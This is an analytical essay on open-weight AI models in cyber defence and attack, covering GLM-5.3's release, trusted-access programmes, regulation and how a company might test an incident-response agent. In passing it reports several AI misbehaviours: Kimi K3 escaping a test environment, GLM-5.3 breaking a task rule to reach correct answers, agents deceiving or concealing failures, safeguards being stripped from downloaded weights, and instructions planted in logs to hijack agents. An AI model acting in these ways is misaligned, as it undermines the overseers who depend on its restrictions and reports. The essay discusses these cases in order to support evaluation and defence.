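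In Toyo Keizai's *弓矢で機関銃には勝てない…一瞬でデータ流出するサイバー攻撃の脅威*, Palo Alto Networks' chief information officer says that large incidents involving AI are rising sharply and that attackers retrain open-weight models into powerful weapons. The company sells protection against such attacks, so these claims need independent confirmation. A rise in reported vulnerabilities isn't enough to confirm them, because many of the people who find and report flaws are defenders using the same models.

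Access to a model probably matters most to moderately skilled attackers. Saxe points out that a skilled, well-funded team can already get into any organisation it wants. Baloo thinks the best argument for restriction concerns everyone below that level, because a capable model can replace years of expertise. The DeepSeek campaign suggests that models hadn't yet fully replaced that expertise, but its agent used old exploits that other people had written, whereas GLM-5.3 can write its own.

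### Refusals, private data and withdrawal

Hugging Face's investigation is good evidence for two parts of the second premise, because hosted services blocked its requests and running GLM-5.2 itself kept the stolen credentials in-house. The third part, withdrawal, had happened a month earlier. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*, 2026).

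One objection is that a defender can switch to another hosted model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout. Opus 4.8 performed best in the log investigations by Kassianik and colleagues, so a team that mainly searched logs would have lost little by switching to it.

Switching to another AI provider doesn't help if every provider's filter blocks the same malware, or if a government order covers several companies. Baloo describes reliance on a handful of AI providers as a concentration risk that security chiefs should manage like any other dependence on a supplier. A downloaded model is the one fallback that no provider can switch off, but it will gradually become outdated if developers stop publishing better ones.

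This premise therefore supports keeping an open-weight model available more than it supports using one for everything.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Baloo defends the third premise by arguing that security work doesn't divide neatly into offence and defence. A team can't decide which flaws to fix first without understanding what an attacker could do with each one. Two outside evaluations, reported in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), found that GLM-5.2 performed on par with leading US models at investigating intrusions and finding vulnerabilities. Kassianik and colleagues ranked it lower on investigations, but their result also suggests that it can do useful work.

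The signatories go further and argue that broad access helps defenders on balance. Saxe's reasons are that defenders outnumber attackers, have more processors, and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release.

Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. His main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a pandemic virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. This is a good objection to a general rule in favour of openness, but it applies less to software, where a company can send a fix to millions of machines overnight.

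Amodei wants rigorous testing before release to settle such questions. Testing can show whether a model can build an exploit, but not how quickly hospitals and water companies will adopt the same model to protect themselves, which Saxe considers decisive.

Finding more flaws can make matters worse if nobody has time to fix them. Baloo says AI-generated vulnerability reports have overwhelmed the volunteers who maintain open-source software, and that the maintainer of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, planned to take a month off from reviewing them. She expects the largest benefit to come from faster repairs. She thinks defenders should gain more than attackers over five years, although she believes attackers have the momentum now.

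### Who can run a large model

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion helps only defenders who can run a capable model. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up 753 gigabytes, more than nine times the memory of the single processor that can run gpt-oss-120b. The smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, has 320 billion.

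Renting the hardware makes this more affordable. Tom's Hardware used a price of about $30 an hour for the full model. At that rate, a 48-hour investigation would cost $1,440, and running the model all year for alert triage would cost about $263,000. Many mid-sized companies could pay for the investigation but not for continuous triage. But renting puts the company's data on someone else's machines, although the model's developer still doesn't receive it.

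Low costs help attackers too. In *a year to fix security*, jyn argues that almost anyone with some savings can run GLM-5.3-Flash day and night, and regards this as a threat. If that is right, the cost of hardware won't stop many defenders from running the model either.

Expertise may be a bigger obstacle than hardware. Many people who host a model fail to secure it, as the exposed models found by SentinelOne and Censys show, and the researchers warn that hackers could take over the host computers for spam or phishing. Nobody seems to have counted how many security teams could run a model like GLM-5.3 safely. Baloo argues that small organisations have the most to gain from AI because they lack staff, but for the same reason they would struggle to run it themselves.

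A small organisation can pay a specialist company to host an open-weight model. This removes the technical burden but brings back some of the dependence that open weights were supposed to avoid under the second premise, because the host may filter requests, as the host of MiMo V2.6 Pro did.

### The case for restriction

The argument for withholding weights is also easiest to assess in steps:

1. Nobody can withdraw weights after publication.
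2. People who download the weights can remove the safeguards.
3. If only trusted defenders have a new capability at first, they have time to find and fix flaws.
4. That time matters because attackers can exploit many flaws faster than organisations patch them.
5. Developers should therefore withhold the weights of their most capable models.

Some of the best-known supporters of these premises don't draw the same conclusion. Amodei wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and would base decisions on the results. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Brockman, warns that newly published open-weight models will probably make the threat much worse, but he tells defenders to hurry rather than calling for a ban. AISI describes open weights as creating "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models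 now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI also recognises the benefits of private hosting and of a model that no provider can change or shut down, and says these need to be balanced against the risk.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The signatories of the July letter acknowledge that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argue that closed models aren't necessarily safe either, since someone could breach or misuse them. In a reply to Amodei, the programmer antirez considers open weights the mildest of the risks and argues that the first serious AI incident will probably happen inside a leading laboratory, as the attack on Hugging Face did.

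This is a good reason to worry about closed models, but it doesn't make open ones safer. Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3 also broke out of a test environment, at AISI, although it didn't try to attack other companies. Only the provider of a hosted model can shut out people who misuse it. CBS News reports, for example, that Anthropic banned accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development.

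The second premise is well established for refusals, which Anthropic removed cheaply from a GLM-5.3 model. Developers could answer it by publishing models that lack the dangerous skill. Tencent took this approach with Hy4, and Moonshot AI took a similar one with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material from training is a good compromise between cost and effectiveness, but not a complete solution. Amodei also considers research on modular training promising.

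If these methods work, the conclusion is too broad, because some very capable models would be safe enough to publish. Ding and Anderson report that the new Chinese models are better at defence and worse at attack. Independent tests should check this.

### Patching before open weights catch up

The third and fourth premises depend on whether defenders can fix flaws before open-weight models catch up. AISI estimates the lag at 4 to 7 months. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that Epoch AI put it at 5 to 22 months in 2024, depending on the task. The two estimates cover different abilities, but defenders probably have less time than they once did.

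A fix takes time to reach users even after someone has written it. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* found a median gap of 19 days between a Firefox fix and its release. Firefox is close to the best case, because it downloads updates automatically and needs only a restart. Organisations typically take many weeks or months to deal with flaws in business software.

Suppose that a closed model has a lead of 120 days, that a developer needs 30 days to write a fix after finding a flaw, and that another 19 days pass before release. Whether users are safe in time depends on when the flaw came to light and how quickly they update:

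| Software and discovery date | Fix installed | Exposure after open weights catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Browser, flaw found on day 0, users update in a day | Day 50 | None |
| Business software, flaw found on day 0, customers take 90 days | Day 139 | 19 days |
| Browser, flaw found on day 90, users update in a day | Day 140 | 20 days |
| Business software, flaw found on day 90, customers take 90 days | Day 229 | 109 days |
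| Device that no longer receives updates | Never | Indefinite |

A delay helps in the first case and shortens the exposure in the next three. It helps in the last only if the owner uses the time to replace the device. OpenAI lists inconsistent patching and such outdated systems among the long-standing weaknesses that attackers already exploit.

Attackers can also study a published patch to work out what it fixed, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. This no longer requires the best closed model. Researchers have used GLM-5.3-Flash to build an exploit from two known flaws. An organisation that takes 90 days to patch is therefore exposed for most of that time, even if no developer ever publishes stronger weights.

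Attackers move quickly once someone has published a demonstration of a flaw. CrowdStrike (2026) found that 88% of the exploitation it observed of such flaws in the first half of 2026 took place within 48 hours of the demonstration's release. This figure covers only flaws that attackers did exploit, so it doesn't show what share of all publicly demonstrated flaws they exploit. A patch may also have been available for weeks before the demonstration. But a monthly patching schedule is too slow for the flaws that attackers choose.

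Developers can also delay publishing weights rather than withhold them permanently. Z.ai gave vetted security partners two weeks to evaluate GLM-5.3 before publishing it. Ding and Anderson report that this was enough time to warn some organisations about flaws, but the wait for a Firefox release alone is typically longer. A delay of several months would protect far more people who update promptly.

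Baloo objects that restrictions can delay defenders more than attackers, as she believes US export controls on encryption did in the 1990s. Her objection applies mostly to flaws that only the victim can fix, such as a company's incorrect firewall rules or forgotten accounts. When a browser developer repairs a flaw, by contrast, everyone who updates benefits, including people with no access to the model that found it.

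Brockman's website is an example of the second kind of problem. He asked an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol to check it. The agent found 13 issues in about 15 minutes, including settings that would have let attackers forge emails from him, and fixed them in about an hour. No software company could have done this for him, but he used a publicly available closed model, so the example supports broad access more than it supports publishing weights.

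### Trusted access at its best

Trusted access can give defenders a capable model without giving it to everyone. OpenAI announced plans for such a programme in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* describes the resulting programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI vets applicants and gives them different levels of access depending on their identity, purpose and security. It monitors the most trusted users more closely and can restrict or revoke their access if it detects misuse. Anthropic's counterpart, Project Glasswing, gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview.

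Trusted access programmes challenge the second premise of the case for openness. If a provider stops refusing a defender's requests, protects the defender's data and keeps the service running, the defender may not need the weights. Trusted access also preserves the time that the case for restriction depends on. Unlike a developer that has released weights by mistake, a provider can correct a mistake in vetting.

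With access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla may also have put more staff on the work, so the increase may not be entirely due to the model. Still, anyone who updated Firefox received the fixes without the model being released to attackers.

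Mozilla is an unusually good candidate, though. It has its own security engineers, and its software has enough users for a provider to make Mozilla a priority. A town council or small hospital has neither advantage. OpenAI plans to reach smaller operators of critical infrastructure through intermediaries, and another industry letter, published by OpenAI, calls on AI companies to give under-resourced defenders funding, training and hands-on help. These plans are a reasonable answer if they work, but jyn notes that both Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak programme became paid products after their initial funding. Some defenders who passed vetting could then be unable to afford access.

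Fast approval matters most to an organisation that is already under attack, and Hugging Face's approval came too late. Brockman advises defenders to apply for the service and practise using it before they need it, which would solve the problem for organisations that plan ahead. Others could hire an incident-response company that already has approval, as long as the provider allows that company to work on clients' data.

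Vetting can also fail if someone steals an account after it is approved. CrowdStrike reports that criminals have hijacked companies' accounts with AI providers, in one case sending nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. Those criminals wanted free computing, but a thief with a trusted account could use it for hacking until the provider noticed.

Another objection is that attackers may not need the capability that trusted access withholds. OpenAI's head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, says that "even capable mid-tier systems can provide meaningful operational advantage". Such models are already public, which limits what restriction can achieve. The programmes still have some value, because Mozilla's repairs also protect users against attackers with weaker models.

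Dependence on the provider is the hardest problem for trusted access to solve. The June order cut off both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the more tightly controlled of the two. Vetting did not protect users, because the government objected to who could use the models, and an approved foreign hospital would have lost access as quickly as anyone else.

Defenders can reduce this dependence by combining both approaches. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, agreed with Brockman in August that defenders need much more help from AI, and wants them to get it through both hosted services and open models (Delangue, 2026). A security team could use trusted access for most of its work and keep a tested open-weight model ready for refusals, outages and data that must stay private. Storing the weights costs little, but the team would need to practise with the model before an incident.

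## From test results to a decision to release or deploy

Test results can inform three decisions. A developer decides whether to publish a model's weights. Once the weights are public, a government institute decides whether to warn people about the model or advise on new rules. An organisation decides which tools to give its own copy. These decisions need different evidence. GLM-5.3's skill at building browser exploits mattered a great deal when Z.ai was deciding how to release it, but a hospital can't use that skill to predict whether its incident-response agent will take the wrong server offline.

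### Who makes each decision

The developer can measure more than anyone else. It has the weights first, knows what went into the training, and can alter the model as an attacker would, which OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Only the developer can still stop the release. But it also has a commercial interest in which results it publishes. A high score on a hacking benchmark is a warning about misuse, but it also advertises the model to security teams, so the developer has a reason to publish it. It has much less reason to publish evidence that the model's refusals are weak.

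An institute such as CAISI or AISI can download an open-weight model and test it without the developer's permission. It can also use the same method on several companies' models, and it has no product to sell. However, CAISI is part of the US government and much of its work compares Chinese models with American ones, so CAISI has a national interest in the outcome.

The institute's main limitation is timing. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a technology company's review of the release, gives download figures for the full model and GLM-5.3-Flash that add up to about 536,000 by 2 September. CAISI published its evaluation on 17 September, according to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*. The total isn't a count of users, because one person may download a model many times, but no finding could have recalled the copies already downloaded. CAISI could still influence which models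 organisations choose, what governments do and how developers handle the next release.

An organisation that wants to use the model can't easily measure the model's hacking ability or rule out a backdoor, but nobody else can test the model on that organisation's logs, with its tools and its list of critical machines. The organisation also suffers from many of the agent's mistakes, which gives it a good reason to test honestly. But the people running the test may have proposed the agent, and a supplier that loses its connection because the agent set a wrong firewall rule has no say in the decision to deploy.

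### Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after completing security assessments and strengthening the safeguards. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese developer had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying weights. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026) also gives the wait as about two weeks. According to noze, Z.ai released the weights on 25 August, eleven days after the announcement.

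ChinaTechNews reports that Z.ai worked with researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and with security companies including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. The article calls this work red-teaming, which in AI usually means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. However, the results it gives are 2,436 verified vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 helped find in 269 software projects, not weaknesses in the model itself. These results are evidence that the model could help defenders and attackers, but they don't show whether its safeguards work.

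Z.ai publicly described three layers of protection: systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is in the weights, so the other two protect only the service that Z.ai hosts. Z.ai also plans to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users, but this restriction applies only to its own service unless the company removed those functions from the published weights. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the model after publication.

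Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), gives capability scores and describes in detail how the company obtained them. For example, Z.ai credited the model with every ExploitBench step it achieved in any of three rounds, which can only raise the score compared with the average of single rounds. But the card contains no refusal rates, jailbreak results or tests of a tampered copy, so readers can't use it to check what the assessments found or what Z.ai changed. In tests that outsiders ran after the release, GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's attack scenarios, and Anthropic got around its refusals with simple techniques.

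A delay can still be useful even if the developer later publishes the weights. It can allow time for patching, let companies that plan to host the model prepare filters, and give the developer a chance to change its mind. Casper and colleagues describe staged deployment as giving people partial access first, watching for unexpected uses, and adjusting the safeguards or the release before publishing. This works only if a bad result can postpone publication. Z.ai set the date in advance and, if noze is right, published three days early. The company may have been willing to wait longer, but the press accounts of its announcement mention no result that would have made it do so.

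The delay also covered only part of the new capability. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash before those of the full model. Anthropic's researchers later used Flash for the exploit that cost $20.40. By 2 September, people had downloaded Flash almost five times as often as the full model.

CAISI published its results 23 days after the date noze gives for the release of the weights. If the testing took all of that time, holding the weights back for less than another month would have given an outside group enough time to test them first. A Chinese company might not want to give unreleased weights to a US agency, but it could choose another tester with no stake in the product.

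Z.ai kept some control through the licence. A company that hosts the full model for others and has more than $10 billion in revenue over twelve months must pass a Z.ai security review before using the model commercially. Z.ai decides what the review covers. This requirement could affect many people, because a large host can screen requests for all its customers. But it doesn't apply to smaller hosts or to Flash, which has the standard MIT licence, and a criminal running a private copy will ignore it.

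### Setting a threshold before the test

If a developer decides what counts as too dangerous only after seeing the test results, it will be tempted to set the limit just above those results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, has compared the cyber thresholds its members set in advance. Most concern one of two abilities: helping people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or carrying out a whole attack without human intervention. The comparison doesn't include Z.ai.

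It is unclear which of these thresholds GLM-5.3 would cross. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it automates the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities. GLM-5.3 found previously unknown flaws and turned them into a working exploit, but researchers guided it, so whether it reaches "High" depends on how much human help still counts as automation. Meta's first threshold requires an automated break-in to a corporate network that follows best practice, such as having every patch installed. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's simulated attacks, but judging whether it met Meta's threshold would require knowing how well those networks were protected.

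The Forum acknowledges that companies still have to judge what "significant" help means, and that there is limited agreement on what counts as security best practice. It also leaves open how much evidence a company needs before deciding that a model has crossed a threshold.

One question the Forum leaves open is how to treat help that is small for each attacker but reaches many novices. This matters more for open weights than for hosted models, because a developer that has published the weights can't limit how many novices benefit.

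Open-weight developers also have fewer options when a model crosses a threshold. Most of these policies then require the company to add safeguards. The host of a closed model can add a stricter classifier or vet users. A developer that wants to publish weights can only withhold them, try to remove the capability, or accept the risk. It would therefore help if the developer said before testing which of these it would do.

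The Forum suggests that the amount of computing used in training could serve as a first filter, followed by a comparison with a reference model. GLM-5.3 shows why the second step is necessary. It scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench as GLM-5.2, although Z.ai built both on the same base model. Z.ai attributes every gain to post-training, the training that follows the initial stage. A filter based mainly on the computing used for the base model would have treated the two almost identically. According to the model card, cyber capability also developed faster than Z.ai expected, so a developer that tests only once, early in post-training, could miss the change.

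### Legal duties in Europe, the United States and China

De Gregorio (2025) explains in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* that the European Union's AI Act applies whenever someone makes a model available in the EU, for example by posting it on Hugging Face. A Chinese developer can therefore have duties under the Act. The Act exempts free and open-source models from many requirements, but not those that pose "systemic risk", a category based on capabilities or training compute. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, and keep them secure. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which is more detailed than the Act.

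De Gregorio argues that both documents suit closed models better than open ones. The draft of the Code that he analysed asks developers to protect unreleased weights from theft and to monitor models after release. Protection from theft no longer matters once the developer has published the weights, and monitoring is hardly possible when people run private copies. The European Commission completed the Code in July 2025, after he wrote, so some details may have changed. The loss of control doesn't affect every duty equally, because a developer can still evaluate a model and a tampered copy of it before publishing the weights.

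He also criticises the open-source exemption as ambiguous. If it requires a developer to release the training data, most open-weight models don't qualify. If public weights are enough, he fears that dangerous models could escape scrutiny. But he also says that a model with systemic risk loses the exemption under either reading, so the ambiguity matters mainly for models that regulators haven't placed in that category. If regulators classified models by training compute alone, they could overlook a model like GLM-5.3, which gained its most dangerous skills late in training.

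De Gregorio would rather regulate specific high-risk capabilities, such as reliably producing exploits for critical flaws, than whole models. He also wants developers to label known offensive capabilities. He would place duties such as watermarking on the people who build systems with a model, because users can strip safeguards like this from the weights. Labels would help organisations choose a model. The duties on system builders make sense for a company's own agent, since the company controls the agent's tools, but attackers won't follow them.

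In the United States, the federal position on open weights was unsettled in 2026. In August, Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. An order like the one in June against two of Anthropic's hosted models could not recall downloaded weights. De Gregorio discusses California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers to take "reasonable care" against critical harms but never became law. He thinks such broad standards favour closed models because open-weight developers can't see how people use theirs. A narrower duty could avoid this problem by covering only what a developer can do before releasing the weights, such as testing a tampered copy.

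In November 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on offensive AI tools. If China adopts the ban, developers may have to treat publishing weights worldwide as an export, depending on the final wording. As far as the reports show, Z.ai's delay three months before the proposal was the company's own decision.

### Deciding which tools to give the agent

The company in the running example has to decide which tools its incident-response agent can use. It can decide on each tool separately, because a model good enough to search logs may not be good enough to change a firewall.

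| Tool | Severity and reversibility of a wrong call | Test that bears on it | Evidence still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log search | Medium to high: an intrusion may go unnoticed. Someone can repeat the search, but the intruder has gained time. | Past incidents with known answers, some with instructions planted in usernames and other log fields | Hijacking rates for current open-weight models reading security logs |
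| Script in a sandbox | Low if the sandbox holds, because the company can discard it. High if the program gets out. | Malware samples, and tasks that the agent can't complete without leaving the sandbox | How often open-weight agents try to get out, as Kimi K3 did at AISI |
| Isolating a machine | Low for most laptops, high for a payroll server. Reconnecting is quick, but the lost work remains lost. | Simulated incidents that include false alarms, where the right action is to do nothing | Error rates on the company's own mix of machines |
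| Changing firewall rules | High: the company can restore the rule in minutes but can't recover stolen data. | Planted requests to open a port, and tasks in which the permitted solution fails | Rates for rare but costly mistakes, which need many test cases |

The company also needs more testing for actions where mistakes are more severe. Suppose the agent will isolate 240 machines a year and the company can tolerate 12 wrong isolations, or 5%. By the rule of three, the agent would have to handle about 60 test isolations without a mistake. If it will also make 120 firewall changes a year and the company can tolerate only one wrong change, or about 0.8%, it would have to make about 360 test changes without a mistake. A mid-sized company might be able to assemble 60 realistic isolation cases but is unlikely to have 360 for the firewall, so it could have enough evidence to let the agent isolate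 machines but not change firewall rules.

The test cases also have to resemble the alerts that the agent will receive. An agent that isolates every machine it sees will get a perfect score if every test incident is a real intrusion, but in use it will be wrong 90% of the time if nine in ten alerts are false alarms.

A correct answer isn't enough if the agent broke a rule to get it. Help Net Security reports that Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code it remembered from training, but the model repeatedly reproduced such code word for word and used it to reach correct answers. A test that counted only correct answers would have recorded these runs as successes. In the company's case, the agent might identify the right laptop after reading private emails it had been told to leave alone. Irregular therefore advises organisations to test how reliably a model follows task restrictions before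 giving it more access, and to monitor its reasoning as well as its actions.

Irregular's result doesn't show that GLM-5.3 would ignore a rule against touching the payroll server, because it may be harder for a model to avoid using what it has memorized than to avoid calling a particular tool. But there are other reasons for caution. The Straits Times reports that Reuters found at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents based on Chinese models deceived, concealed failures or tried to get around restrictions. The company can test directly whether the agent follows its rules by giving it tasks that are easier to complete if it breaks those rules.

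### Why the test must match the deployment

A test result applies to the whole system tested, including the model version, scaffold and reasoning setting. Irregular used the official GLM-5.3 release. Z.ai ran many of its own tests in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming agents, with reasoning set to maximum. A company that runs a smaller copy in its own scaffold with less reasoning will have an agent that neither Irregular nor Z.ai tested.

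Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. At four bits per parameter, GLM-5.3 would take up about 377 gigabytes instead of 753. Within about a week of the release, other developers had published several quantised versions, and Hugging Face later listed 37. Rounding the weights may hardly change the model's average score, but it can change a close decision between isolating a machine and searching another log. The test result for the official weights is therefore only a starting point for assessing a quantised version. An official fine-tuned successor also needs a new test, even if it has the same architecture, as the difference between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 shows.

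**Scaffold and tools.** The scaffold controls how much of a log the model receives, how many steps it can take and what happens after an error. Tool names can also matter, since o4-mini chose harmful tools much more often when their names sounded harmless. Adding a tool can affect cases that don't need it, because the scaffold includes every tool's description in the text the model processes at each step. So the company should rerun the whole test after adding a tool, not only the cases that involve it.

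**Permissions and monitoring.** If the test agent can only read data, the company won't find out what it does when it can change things. The test also needs any restrictions the real agent has, because an agent that is blocked may look for another route. Human approval is harder to reproduce, because an evaluator who knows that some of the proposed actions are wrong will probably catch more of them than a tired analyst on a night shift. A realistic test would give approvers the same information and the same few minutes they would have in an incident, and would use the same monitoring, with the same delay before anyone sees an alarm.

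Repeating a test is easier if the company keeps a fixed set of cases and compares the old and new versions on each one. Suppose it switches to a quantised copy and reruns 200 cases. The copy gets six cases wrong that the original got right, and one right that the original got wrong. McNemar's test gives (|6 − 1| − 1)² / 7 ≈ 2.3, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 13% of the time. This isn't strong evidence that the copy is worse overall. But someone should still look at each of the seven changed cases, and if one of the new errors opened the firewall to an attacker, the company shouldn't wait for a significant result before investigating it.

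Open weights make it easier to know when to repeat the test, because a downloaded model stays the same until the company replaces it. The provider of a hosted model can update the model or its filters at any time, and a customer may notice only when the agent behaves differently. Attacks change in both cases, though, so if a company never updates the planted instructions in its test, the test will gradually become outdated.

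### What small teams could share

A security team of three people may not be able to do all of this. It may lack the hardware to run a second copy of the model, and it is even less likely to have 60 incidents with known answers. It can still reject unsuitable models with little work, because most of the work goes into confirming that a good model is good enough. A model that takes a wrong containment action in 65% of incidents, as DeepSeek 3.2 did in *OpenSec*, has only about a 4% chance of handling three incidents without one.

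Small teams also don't need to measure everything themselves. A model's hacking ability, its refusals after tampering and its resistance to known hijacking attacks depend much less on who uses it. An institute could test these once for each release and for the most popular quantised copies. The published assessment would be useful to a particular team only if it identified the exact weights by their hash and described the quantisation, scaffold, reasoning setting and tools. Z.ai's model card provides several of these details for its capability scores, and noze values them because they let a third party repeat or dispute the results. An assessment of safeguards with the same detail would help defenders more.

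An industry group could maintain a shared set of simulated incidents, with logs, planted instructions, false alarms and restrictions that the agent has some incentive to break. Each team would connect its own agent, run the shared cases and add a few about its most important machines. A company that hosts a model for many customers could run the shared cases for all of them, because they use the same weights and often the same tools. Because the company would be testing a service it sells, customers would have reason to ask for the individual results as well as the average.

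Shared tests can become less reliable as they become better known, because developers may train on them by accident and attackers can practise on them. The group could keep some cases private and replace the public ones regularly, although someone would have to pay for that work.

A shared test can't cover which server runs the payroll, what the agent's account can reach, or how quickly a manager answers the phone at night, so the team has to check these itself. If it has time to check only log search, it can give the agent log search first and add the other tools after testing them.
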